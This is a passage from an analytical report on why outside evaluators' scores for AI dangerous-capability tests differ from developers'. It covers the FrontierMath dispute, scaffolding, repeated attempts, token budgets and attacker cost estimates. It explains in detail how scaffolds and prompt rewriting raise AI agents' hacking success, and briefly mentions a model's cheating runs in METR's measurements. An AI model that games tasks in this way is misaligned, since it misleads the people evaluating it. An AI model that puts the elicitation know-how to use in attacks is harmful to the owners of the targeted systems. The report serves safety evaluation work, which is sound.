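**Publishing only the successes.** When many outside teams test a model, one may beat the developer's result by chance. Publishing only the successes also exaggerates the size of the gap. If ten teams each write 40 tasks of equal difficulty for a model whose true success rate is 20%, the luckiest team can expect to score about 30%. If only that team publishes, readers see a gap of 10 points that doesn't exist. A single team that tries ten set-ups and reports the best one has a similar problem. The remedy is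 to ask how many set-ups the team tried, and to have it rerun the best one on tasks that weren't used to choose it.

Selection can also happen inside a single test. When ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs a benchmark of visual puzzles, tested o3 at its highest reasoning setting, the model returned answers to only 37 of 100 puzzles in one set and got 82% of those right. But answers to easier puzzles tended to come back first, so ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) warned against treating the figure as representative. The score on all 100 puzzles could be anywhere from about 30%, if every missing answer was wrong, to about 93%, if every one was right.

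### The dispute over o3 and FrontierMath

In the best-known dispute about mismatched scores, the outside result was lower than the developer's. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems written for Epoch AI, when most rival models scored around 2%. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and within days Epoch published its own result of about 10%. Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3* that the model had performed worse than OpenAI originally stated.

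The two tests differed in at least three ways. The first announcement disclosed the heavy use of computing power, though a casual listener could have missed it. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that o3 got over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", according to Candid.Technology. OpenAI also confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the December preview and that customers could not use as much computing power as the preview had used. On ARC Prize's own puzzles, the preview scored 76% at its low-compute setting, while the released model scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium.

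The third difference was the set of problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, OpenAI may have used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. This can't explain the whole gap. A quarter of 180 is 45, and if the later set contained the earlier one, 45 correct answers would still be 15.5% of 290, even if o3 had failed every problem that Epoch added. (It would be 12% if the 45 had included all ten problems that Epoch made public and left out of the 290.) Since o3 presumably solved some of the added problems too, computing power, the model and possibly a better scaffold must account for most of the difference.

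A smaller model, o3-mini, showed a similar gap. OpenAI reported 32% when the model could run Python code, while Epoch got 11% with its own scaffold. In a comment under the blog post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, noted that OpenAI had announced two scores for each model, one of about 10% or less and one of 25% or more. He was fairly sure the public couldn't get the higher performance. Glazer had read the reasoning behind o3-mini's high score, which was extremely long, and the model used the extra length to catch its own mistakes and start again. Epoch's 10% for o3 is therefore quite consistent with the lower of OpenAI's two figures.

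A less innocent explanation would be that OpenAI trained its model on the benchmark's answers. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, and Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledged that the company had the problems and solutions for all but 50 of the 300 questions it commissioned. Access to the answers doesn't show that OpenAI trained on them. Comparing the model's results on the 50 withheld questions with its results on the rest would be a good way to check.

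Nobody outside OpenAI could run the one-factor comparison for o3, because OpenAI never made the preview model or its internal set-up public. If FrontierMath had been a test of dangerous capabilities, the gap would have given no reason to accuse OpenAI of under-elicitation. OpenAI's score was higher than any customer could reach, as a cautious developer should want. The reasonable complaint was that the publicity could easily lead people to think the 25% described the product they would be able to buy.

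If an outsider scores higher on today's FrontierMath than a developer did in 2025, much of the gain may come from changes Epoch AI has made to the benchmark. In November 2025, Epoch raised its token budget tenfold because models were increasingly running out of tokens. In June 2026, it released a new version that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

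### When a gap could change the conclusion about a threshold

A gap that remains after these checks matters under a framework only if it could change the conclusion about a capability threshold. A reader can test this by writing out the developer's argument, replacing the developer's score with the corrected outside score, and checking whether the conclusion still follows.

In the invented example, suppose the developer treats 60% as its warning line. The full outside result of 65% is above the line, but its confidence interval extends down to 50%. If the reference attacker could get the scaffold and the tokens but could not train the model, the relevant score is 50%, below the line. So a gap of 45 points that is certainly not due to chance may not change the classification. If the warning line were 40%, the developer would have good reason to reopen its decision based on the same table.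 Even a gap of three points could be reason to reopen it, if the developer had relied on being two points below the line.

Other evidence may also support the conclusion. METR got two very different estimates of the length of task GPT-5.6 Sol could handle, depending on how it counted cheating. Discarding the runs with cheating gave a third estimate of 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR could still judge that Sol fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, because it also relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend. A fourth estimate from an outsider using the same method would probably not have changed that judgement, but evidence that the other benchmark scores were too low might have.

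Single striking demonstrations are the hardest to judge, because many thresholds describe something a model can do repeatedly or across many targets. OpenAI's Critical threshold in cybersecurity, for instance, refers to *many* well-protected systems, so one working attack on one browser would not show that a model had reached it. But one reason OpenAI gave for classifying Sol below Critical was that the model had difficulty turning crashes into controlled attacks. If Sol later produced a complete browser attack without help, that would undermine this reason, and OpenAI would need to run more tests or show that its remaining reasons were enough.

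Developers have an interest in calling every gap immaterial, but that defence has two limits. A company that promised a certain kind of elicitation and didn't do it has broken its promise, whether or not the classification would have changed. An immaterial error can also become material later, when the developer judges a new model by comparing it with the old one. Anthropic classified Claude Opus 5.5 largely by comparing it with Claude Mythos 5.1, so if an outsider showed that Anthropic had underestimated Mythos 5.1, the conclusion about Opus 5.5 would need to be reconsidered.

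## Judging added scaffolding, tools and expert prompting

Whether the developer should have tried a scaffold like the outside team's depends partly on how hard it was to obtain and what it does. The team may have downloaded it for free or spent months building it. Some scaffolds only let a model use skills it already has, while others do part of the task themselves.

### How a scaffold raises a score

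A language model by itself only produces text. To attack a server, it needs software, called a scaffold, that runs the commands it writes and returns the output. In the standard loop, called ReAct, the model writes a short thought, takes an action and reads the result, then repeats until it submits an answer or runs out of turns. More elaborate scaffolds prompt the model to plan before it acts, keep a record of what it has tried, summarise that record when it gets too long, or use a second copy of the model to check the work. They also specify what to do when a command fails, hangs or is malformed.

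Each of these additions raises a model's score only if the model was losing points without it. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, ran five models in four public scaffolds, and also ran Claude and GPT in their vendors' own scaffolds. On 63 hard command-line tasks, Claude Opus 5 solved 36 in the OpenHands scaffold and 19 in PI, while GPT-6 Astra solved 31 in OpenHands and 38 in PI. OpenHands was the best scaffold for Claude and the worst for GPT, and PI was the reverse. Claude's 17-task difference is too large to attribute to chance, though GPT's seven-task difference could be noise.

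Li and colleagues found part of the explanation in the logs. They examined 192 failures, and in 180 of them the model responded without prompting from the scaffold. The important factor was usually whether the scaffold clearly reported that something had gone wrong. PI sets no default time limit on commands, and 34 runs froze waiting for a command that never finished. GPT-6 Astra set its own limits on most commands and did well in PI. Kimi K3 often sends malformed commands. It had trouble in OpenHands, which ends a run after several identical errors and stopped 48 Kimi runs that way.

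Many scaffold changes make much less difference. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three popular coding scaffolds (also called harnesses) and repeated many of the runs unchanged. On 45 hard software repairs, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of a median of 13% of the tasks, and so did rerunning the same scaffold. Claude Opus 5.5 solved between 36 and 38 tasks in all three. Liu and Han did find real effects for particular pairings of model and scaffold. One scaffold lowered one model's score by 8 to 9 points on a larger test, probably because it didn't let the model continue an answer that had hit the length limit. They also calculate that a test of 45 tasks would detect a real difference of 13 points only about half the time. An outsider who claims that a new scaffold added ten points on a test of that size should first run the developer's scaffold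 twice to see how much the score varies by chance.

### The 28-point difference on GAIA

The largest effect in a preregistered comparison comes from Starace's study of GAIA, a benchmark of everyday assistant tasks. He used 53 easier questions and 86 harder ones, which require a model to search the web, read files and combine several steps. He compared three scaffolds. The first was plain ReAct, the second divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater that reviewed progress, and the third wrote a complete plan before using any tools. The five models were three sizes of Claude, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.5. Starace completed 5,907 of the 6,255 planned attempts.

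On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater, excluding runs broken by a software defect. The more structured scaffolds used fewer tool calls. Across all models, they also reached the right answer in 57% and 51% of attempts that had a tool error, compared with 38% for ReAct.

The way the scaffolds organised the work probably explains only part of the 28 points. ReAct used a different web tool from the other two scaffolds, which had almost equal advantages over it for Opus in Starace's statistical model, so the tool may explain much of the difference. Starace also turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning to save money, which no developer looking for a model's best performance would do, and a scaffold that makes the model plan may partly replace that reasoning. A developer that gave its model a poor search tool would still be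 at fault, but a critic can't assume that organising the work better would by itself add 28 points to a normal test.

Starace's predictions about what would help were often wrong. He expected the scaffold that planned everything in advance to do best on questions with attached documents, but it didn't. Developers can't reliably choose a scaffold by intuition either, so they have to try several.

### Palisade's experiments with hacking challenges

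Palisade Research, which studies AI hacking abilities, has done some of the most useful work on how much effort a good scaffold takes. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reports the group's results on InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 high-school-level hacking challenges. The benchmark's creators had reported that GPT-4 solved 40, and Google DeepMind that Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of the 81 it attempted. Palisade's agent solved 81 of 85, or 95%.

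Comparing Palisade's 95% with DeepMind's 29% exaggerates the elicitation gap, because the models and task sets differed. Comparing GPT-4o's results in two scaffolds is fairer. In a scaffold modelled on the original, GPT-4o solved 26 of the 85 tasks in one attempt and 43 in ten attempts. In Palisade's final scaffold, with GPT-4o also writing the plans, it solved 79 in five attempts. It solved 36 more tasks with half as many attempts, so extra attempts can't explain the gain.

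The changes were ordinary engineering. The original scaffold showed the model only its last five commands and cut each result to 500 characters. Palisade kept the full history and raised the limit to 3,500 characters. It also installed the programs the model kept trying to use and forced the model's commands into a valid format. Switching to ReAct then brought GPT-4o to 83% with ten turns per task. Adding a planning step by the stronger model o1-preview and raising the limit to 30 turns brought the agent to 95%. A more complicated design that explored several lines of attack in parallel did no better.

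Turtayev and colleagues also changed one part of the final agent at a time. It solved eight fewer tasks with the old command format, four fewer when they went back to ten turns, and three fewer when they removed either the planning step or the extra programs. The result therefore didn't depend on any single idea.

The 95% still somewhat overstates the agent's ability. Palisade improved the agent while testing it on the same 85 tasks and reported no results on a separate set. The model had probably also seen parts of the benchmark in training, since on one task the agent used a web address from a different task. But that exposure would have raised its score in the old scaffold too.

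Palisade then invited others to compete. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes two hacking competitions in March 2025 where AI agents played against human teams, with $7,500 in prizes for the AI teams. Some entrants reported how much work they had put in.

| Agent | Work on the scaffold | First event, 20 challenges | Second event, 62 challenges |
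|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | About 500 developer-hours | 19 | 20 |
| Imperturbable | 17 developer-hours | 19 | Did not enter |
| Palisade's Claude Code | Standard product with a prompt for hacking challenges | 19 | 5 |
| Palisade's ReAct agent with planning | Developed for the earlier study | 14 | 2 |

At the first event, 17 hours of work produced results as good as 500 hours did, though the challenges were too easy to separate the best agents. Palisade had chosen the difficulty so that its own ReAct agent would solve about half of the challenges, but most of the other agents solved far more. A competent team can therefore misjudge what other teams will achieve, even on tasks it selected itself.

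CAI's large lead at the second event can't be credited entirely to 500 hours of work, because about two thirds of the challenges required the agent to interact with a remote machine, and Palisade's set-up wasn't designed for that. If a developer made the same omission, an outsider who fixed it would have strong evidence of careless testing. The omission can't explain the whole lead, though, because Claude Code solved only five of the roughly 20 challenges it could still attempt. Petrov and Volkov also let the teams use different models, so the table can't show how much any scaffold added.

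### Whether stronger models need less scaffolding

Several results suggest that better scaffolding helps newer models less. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared the strongest models in a basic ReAct loop with the best outside agents on SWE-bench, a software repair benchmark. The outside agents' advantage peaked at almost 40% in late 2024, and later results showed signs that the gap was narrowing. AISI warns that this may be because the benchmark has become too easy, or because scaffold builders have not caught up with the newest models.

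METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested whether METR's own simple scaffolds were limiting models' performance. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, the programming products sold by the models' developers, and estimated how long a task each model could handle. Neither product was significantly better than METR's scaffolds. Giving Opus four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed the result. However, both products are designed for users who check in on the work, and GPT-5 sometimes ended a run by offering more help even though there was no user to respond.

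Simulated network attacks show a similar change. According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 3.5 stopped before finding a target when it had only a command line and standard hacking tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the same kind of tools, recognised a vulnerable program within minutes.

In Starace's results, the gap between the best and worst scaffold shrank with model size on the easier GAIA questions, from 25 points for the smallest Claude model to 13 for the middle one and 3 for the largest. It did not shrink this way on the harder questions, where the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. GPT-5.5 had a gap of only 6 points on the harder questions, so the large gaps there may be particular to Claude. Li and colleagues also found a large gap on difficult tasks for a newer and stronger Claude model.

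*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) helps to reconcile these findings. They ran ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 work tasks and found that the average scores of stronger models varied less between scaffolds, with a rank correlation of −0.76. But the share of tasks completed in full by GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest average score, still varied by 9 percentage points. Full completion is the better guide for tests like ExploitGym, which give no partial credit.

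The elicitation gap is probably smaller on tasks that a model already handles well and larger on harder ones. Dangerous-capability tests are meant to be hard, so a developer shouldn't treat its model's strength as evidence that a basic agent loop is enough.

### Whether the scaffold was within reasonable reach

A developer can use any scaffold that is public when it runs its tests, and any in its own products, such as OpenAI's Codex. But it can't assume its own product is the best choice. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, Claude Code gave Opus 5 its highest score on two of three benchmarks, but Codex didn't give GPT-6 Astra its highest score on any of them.

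A developer usually could not have used someone else's private scaffold, unless it could have invited the owner to test the model. For example, XBOW (2026), a company that sells automated security testing, had a couple of weeks of early access to GPT-5.5 and ran it inside its own agent.

The hours spent matter too, but which hours to count depends on whether the scaffold was public. If it was, a reviewer should count the time needed to connect it to the test, not the time its creators spent building it. A poor connection can greatly lower the score. Liu and Han cite a scaffold that scored 19.1% on a benchmark with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one.

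If the outsiders built something new, their working time is the right measure of their effort. AISI spent two weeks improving a scaffold on a separate set of tasks and gained nearly 10 points on its cyber tests. The improved scaffold also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens the old one needed, which could let someone with much less money carry out an attack. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of its models. The European Code's example of 20 business days is 160 hours for one person. So a few person-weeks of work seems normal for a serious tester. Five hundred hours is about three months for one engineer, and a developer would need a particular reason to spend that much, such as a result just below a threshold.

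A reviewer also has to ask whether the scaffold is general or whether its builders tuned it to the test items. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) includes an agent that a program improved using feedback from the same tasks on which it was later scored. The paper warns that the agent's gains don't show that it would do better in a fair comparison. A reviewer can check for this kind of tuning by running the scaffold on tasks its builders never used.

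Tools can also do most of a task themselves, as in the pipeline that Riegler and colleagues built. Anthropic describes tests in which no model the researchers tried could complete a multistage attack in any of ten simulated networks without Incalmo, a toolkit for attacking computer networks. But Incalmo supplied information about the networks' flaws and exploited them automatically, and its builders made some of the tools with those scenarios in mind. A developer that didn't build such a toolkit for its own test wasn't necessarily careless.

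Tuning can be fair, because a real attacker may also spend weeks adapting tools to one kind of target. But it shouldn't rely on knowing the answer, which an attacker wouldn't have. The same distinction applies to expert prompting. The entrant who spent 17 hours told the model not to guess flags, to inspect each task before choosing a strategy, and to prefer tools that language models can use easily. Any competent tester could write those instructions, but writing a prompt that names the vulnerable file requires having already found the flaw.

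### A public loop and a specialist system

Suppose a developer had released GPT-4o in late 2024 and reported that it solved only 26 of the 85 InterCode tasks (31%), and an outsider then got 83% with ReAct. The scenario is invented, but the scores are Palisade's. The developer should have tried ReAct, even under a clause that promises only "appropriate" scaffolding, because it had been public for more than a year, works on many kinds of tasks and is easy to set up. If the developer had already reported 83% and Palisade then reached 95% after weeks of refinement, the difference would be weak evidence of careless testing.

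Specialist systems are harder to judge, partly because outsiders can seldom rerun a developer's own tests. Google's Project Naptime did rerun one in 2024, a hacking benchmark from Meta. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions reports that third parties used scaffolding to show more cyber capability in some models than pre-release testing had measured. XBOW's result for GPT-5 is a prominent recent example, although XBOW and OpenAI used different tests.

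In August 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 performed about as well as its older model o3 on hacking challenges and could not complete any of OpenAI's simulated network attacks unaided. De Moor and Ziegler (2025) reported in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* that GPT-5 raised their system's pass rate on an internal benchmark from 55% to 79%. With GPT-5, the system also broke into nearly twice as many live targets in the same time. But the 55% came from a mixture of Claude and Gemini models in XBOW's scaffold, so the comparison shows that GPT-5 worked better in that scaffold than the earlier models did, not how much the scaffold added to GPT-5. To measure that, XBOW would have to run GPT-5 in a plain loop on the same benchmark.

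Even if that test revealed a large gap, it would be hard to call OpenAI careless for not building such a system. XBOW's specialists had designed tools especially for language models, used separate agents to focus the models on different kinds of flaw, and added a coordinator to direct the work. The system was private and evidently took months to develop, since they had already tried DeepSeek R1, o3 and Grok-4 in it. XBOW has a commercial interest in emphasising what its platform adds, yet de Moor and Ziegler say they don't dispute OpenAI's own assessment.

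A critic could more reasonably ask why OpenAI didn't invite XBOW to test GPT-5 before release. OpenAI had not relied on its own staff alone, since it had brought in Irregular to test the model on a range of hacking tasks. But XBOW has since had early access to GPT-5.5, so OpenAI can no longer say that XBOW's system is unavailable to it. The judgment also depends on which attacker the tests are meant to represent, because a well-funded group might be able to build a similar system but a lone criminal could not.

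### The objection that nobody can try every scaffold

Developers can fairly reply that the number of possible scaffolds is endless, so no developer can prove that its own is the best. According to Liu and Han, popular scaffolds get more than two new versions a day. The best choice also depends on the task. For four of the five models that Li and colleagues tested, the best scaffold changed from one benchmark to another.

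Trying several scaffolds is affordable, though. GPT-6 Astra cost $4.66 per task in PI and $19.94 in another public scaffold, or about $300 and $1,250 for the whole 63-task test. The staff time needed to connect the scaffolds properly probably costs more. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who analysed a public database of agent results, recommend running several scaffolds and taking the best score when measuring a model's maximum capability.

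A developer with a good general-purpose scaffold may not gain much performance by trying others. Yao and colleagues found that choosing a separate scaffold for each model raised the share of new tasks completed in full by only about 2.5 percentage points over using one scaffold for all models. Trying two or three well-known scaffolds should normally be enough to satisfy a clause that promises "appropriate" scaffolding.

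To show that it kept its promise to use the best scaffolds available, OpenAI would need a record of its search: which scaffolds it considered and when, why it rejected some, how the others did on practice tasks, and how many hours its staff spent connecting them. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) divides published hacking scaffolds into light loops, moderate ones, and complex systems with many tools or several models, so a sensible search would include some of each. The final score should come from tasks that OpenAI did not use to choose a scaffold.

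*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) proposes that researchers publish "Harness Cards" describing the scaffold behind each score. A developer could add its search record to the card, leaving out details that would help attackers. An outsider who beat the score could see whether the developer had tried the same scaffold, had a good reason to reject it, or had finished testing before the scaffold came out. If the developer has no record and a free scaffold released before its tests beats its score by a wide margin, the developer should have to explain why it didn't find or use that scaffold.

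## Judging added attempts, computing and working time

An outsider can beat a developer's score just by letting the model try more often or work longer, without building new software. This takes money and patience but little skill, so many misusers could do the same. Whether the developer should have allowed for it depends on how quickly success grows with the budget and whether the reference attacker could afford what the outsider spent.

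### Many attempts at the same task

Suppose a model has a probability *p* of solving a task on each independent attempt. The chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. A model with a 5% success rate has a 36% chance of failing 20 times in a row. With a 1% success rate, the chance of at least one success is 11% in 12 attempts and 63% in 100. A developer that made 12 attempts and an outsider who made 100 can therefore report very different results even if the model was equally capable in both tests.

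Testers call this measure pass@k. They can't simply put their measured success rate into the formula, because the answer is biased, as Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) showed in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. Their solution is to make *n* attempts, where *n* is at least *k*, count the successes *c*, and compute

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The result is the probability that *k* attempts drawn at random from the *n* would include a success. With one success in 20 attempts, the estimate for ten attempts is 50%, while the simple formula with *p* = 5% gives only 40%. Testers then average the estimates over all the tasks.

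A single-attempt average isn't enough to predict a model's score over many attempts. A model that solves each of 40 tasks 5% of the time should score about 64% with 20 attempts per task, but a model that always solves two of the tasks and can never solve the other 38 will stay at 5%. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives an invented example in which a model scores 53% on one set of tasks and 13% on another in a single attempt. By 20 attempts, it does better on the second set because the first includes a task it almost never solves. A kind of attack that seems infeasible in a single-attempt test can therefore be more likely than other kinds to succeed for someone who keeps trying.

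### Locked accounts, lessons learned and answer keys

The formula assumes that every attempt starts fresh with the same chance of success, which often isn't true of real attacks. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes targets that an attacker can reset, such as a program copied to the attacker's own machine, from targets that stay changed after an attempt. A login page, for example, may lock an account after several failures. An attacker may get only one real try at such a target, so a score based on the best of 20 attempts overstates the danger unless the attacker can practise on a copy first.

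The formula also leaves out that a model may do better on its next attempt if it reads the record of its last failure. In tests at the research institute RAND, described in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), one model saved time and money by building on what a different model had already done to the same target.

The measure also assumes that someone can tell which attempt worked. Chen and colleagues had a model write 100 programs for each of 164 problems. The model solved 77.5% of the problems when they used the problems' own tests to pick a program, but only 44.5% when they picked the program the model had given the highest probability. A hacker can usually tell whether a break-in worked. Someone who asks for 100 versions of a laboratory protocol has no such test, and may need weeks and expensive materials to try even one.

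In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), AISI researchers measured how much models gain from being told whether their answers are right. They let models resubmit answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Resubmitting added 25 points when the researchers told the model whether each answer was right, and 9 when they didn't. Even the 9-point gain depends on someone being able to tell the correct answer from the wrong ones. An outsider who beats the developer's hacking score with the best of many attempts has shown something a criminal could use. For a biology score, the outsider should also explain how the reference attacker would know which answer to follow.

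### How hacking success grows with tokens

A model can keep working on the same attempt instead of starting again. In their joint study of models from 2025, AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular up to 1,000 turns. Recent models could productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers typically allowed. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rates grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI illustrates this with a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million.

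McFadyen and colleagues then looked for plateaus across seven benchmarks, including two of AISI's own cybersecurity tests. They used a simple scaffold that summarised earlier work when the record grew too long, and ran each task five times under each condition.

| Test | Largest budget (tokens) | What the larger budget added | Did scores level off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's 71 hacking challenges | 50 million | About 8% of tasks needed more than 10 million | Not for any of ten models |
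| The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated network attack | 100 million | No model finished with less than 30 million | For two of five models |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 10 million | 1.3 points over 7.3 million | Not for any of six models |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 30 million | 0.3 points over 16 million | For some models |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 11.7 points over 1 million | Mainly for the oldest models |
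| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 11.9 points over 64,000 | For most models |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 10 million | 0.3 points over 16,000 | For all six models |

A curve counted as still rising if it was gaining at least one percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens. A curve that barely meets this low standard is unlikely to change a decision about a threshold. The level at which a curve flattens matters too. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off, apparently because it had reached the limit of its ability, while Claude Mythos Preview levelled off after completing most of the attack. On AISI's shorter challenges, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks within AISI's standard cap of 2.5 million tokens. When a model is that close to 100%, a flat curve may only mean that the tasks are too easy.

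A token cap distorts results most on long tasks. According to AISI, the tokens an agent needs grow with the time the task would take a person, from thousands for one minute of human work to millions for an hour and billions for a week. The variation around this trend is large, and AISI has checked it only for cybersecurity and software, but it can still help a reader identify a cap that is too low. For example, a developer that allowed 2 million tokens for tasks that take an expert two days probably stopped the model too early to show whether it could complete them. AISI estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of task the strongest models can complete 80% of the time from about 2 hours to 14.

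Clock time can also be the constraint. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), where an agent writes practice tasks for another model, extending the time limit from 45 to 180 minutes raised one agent's score from 0.18 to 0.54. The agent needed the time to run the other model and adjust the difficulty of its tasks. More time doesn't always help, though. On an astronomy problem in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), a larger budget improved results when the agent knew enough about the task and made them worse when the agent knew nothing, apparently because the agent pursued a wrong approach further.

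Many short attempts aren't a substitute for one long one. McFadyen and colleagues compared a single long run with ten runs that shared the same total budget. The ten runs did much better on Humanity's Last Exam, scoring 61% against 42%. On FrontierMath and the two software tests, they did better only near the largest budget, and for some of the newest models they did worse. A developer that made a dozen short attempts at a hacking task can't assume they covered what one long attempt would find.

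### What $36 of computing bought in the Princeton study

Wei and colleagues, most of them at Princeton, asked how far an attacker could improve an agent with a small fixed budget and no outside help. They used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, a model with public weights, and tested it on 36 challenges from InterCode-CTF, the benchmark that Palisade used. The budget was eight hours on an H100, a processor widely used for AI, which would have cost less than $36 to rent. The agent could spend it in five ways:

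- making repeated attempts;
- taking more turns within an attempt;
- rewriting its own prompt after each failure;
- training on its own successful runs;
- redesigning the steps it followed.

The unimproved agent solved 58% of the challenges in an average single attempt. The best use of the budget raised this to above 81%, a relative gain of more than 40%. Rewriting the prompt helped most, and it beat plain repetition because the agent could learn from its last failure. Lengthening the attempts helped less and less, because the agent often got stuck repeating one command. Training and redesign used up much of the budget before the attack began, so they were less attractive to an attacker with such a small budget.

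The study is good evidence that a reference attacker with very little money can do better than a single plain attempt. It is weaker evidence that developers' actual tests are too weak, because its baseline was one attempt. Wei and colleagues list 12 attempts in OpenAI's tests of o3 and o4-mini and 30 in Anthropic's tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which would capture part of the gain. Neither company had its model rewrite its prompt between attempts, according to the same list. Rewriting the prompt takes one extra model call per attempt, so a developer would find it hard to justify leaving it out of a hacking test today.

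### Converting outside effort into an attacker's cost

To compare an outside result with what the reference attacker could manage, a reviewer should work out how much money, time and skill it took. Irregular proposes measuring the money as cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. At $10 per attempt, about AISI's average under the 50-million-token limit, a 5% success rate works out to $200 per success. An attacker who wants a 90% chance of at least one success needs 45 attempts, or $450. The outsiders' total bill is usually the wrong figure because they paid to test dozens of tasks, while a criminal may need only one target.

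Token counts are a poor guide to cost. AISI's most expensive run under the 50-million-token limit cost less than $60, but *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) puts the cost of a run on AISI's simulated networks, with a 100-million-token limit, at $3,000 to $5,000. Doubling the token limit can't account for that difference, so a reviewer should ask the outsiders what they paid.

A METR (2026) note on measuring model ability suggests converting human and machine spending into a common unit, such as dollars, which makes them easy to add. Thirty hours of an engineer's time at $100 an hour costs $3,000, far more than the $450 spent on computing. The reviewer should separate the hours outsiders spent once, building their set-up, from the hours each new target would need.

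Skill should be judged separately from money, because a novice with $3,000 can't easily hire a specialist willing to commit a crime. The RAND study is useful here because it reports time, money and skill. Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6, solved every challenge from an earlier RAND experiment in less than an hour each, for under $20 in total. The prompts contained no real hacking knowledge, and a person stepped in only to deal with stalled processes. In the earlier experiment, people using chatbots from August 2025 had almost never solved the harder challenges, even with eight hours. No defenders were watching the targets, but a novice could clearly have supplied the time, money and skill required.

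The table applies the comparison to three outside results and two attackers, all invented.

| What the outsiders used | Lone criminal with $1,000 and no training | Small organisation with $50,000 and two engineers |
|---|---|---|
| 45 runs at $10, public agent, plain prompts | Within reach | Within reach |
| 2,000 runs at $10, public agent, plain prompts | Too expensive | Within reach |
| 45 runs at $10, with 80 hours of guidance from a leading specialist | Too skilled | Out of reach unless it can hire the specialist |

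If the reference attacker could achieve a demonstrated result, the developer should have tested with a budget as large as the one used in the demonstration, or estimated what such a budget would produce. The relevant amount is what the attacker would be willing to spend, which depends on the expected gain, so someone expecting a $50,000 ransom has little reason to stop at $450.

A developer may reply that it would notice and ban an account long before the 45th attempt. That could be true if the model runs only on the developer's servers, but this argument about safeguards supports releasing the model despite its capability. It does not make a low capability score accurate.

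### Estimating the result of a larger budget

Extrapolation takes fewer resources than testing, and Microsoft's policy explicitly calls for it, but its errors can be very large. Suppose a developer makes 12 attempts at each task and 80% of the tasks remain unsolved. If all the tasks are equally hard, making 120 attempts at each would cut the unsolved share to 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, and raise the score to 89%. If the model can't solve the remaining tasks at all, the score would stay at 20%. This range follows from a bound in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) and leaves out sampling error.

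The full record of how often the model solved each task narrows the range, though sometimes not by much. Singh and Singh took public data with 10,000 attempts per task and asked what a tester with only 16 attempts per task could have concluded about the failure rate at 1,000. The highest possible failure rate was 1.5 times the lowest in the best case and more than 2,600 times the lowest in the worst. Adding tasks doesn't solve the problem, because a task the model fails 16 times out of 16 could have a true success rate of zero or one in a thousand. A larger factor can still matter less than a smaller one. If the failure rate is between 0.001% and 2.6%, the score is above 97% either way, while a failure rate between 50% and 75% means the score could be anywhere from 25% to 50%.

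A better statistical method helps if its assumptions hold. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, found that the usual method, drawing a straight line through the logarithms of the scores, sometimes predicted success rates above 100%. They instead estimated how difficulty varies across the tasks and used more of their attempts on the hardest ones. Their predictions came closest to the true results on three datasets. But their method assumes a particular shape for the spread of difficulty. Singh and Singh found that a forecast of the same type understated the remaining failures on one mathematics test by a factor of at least 85. The method also excludes attempts that build on earlier ones, and the Princeton agent made its best gains through such attempts.

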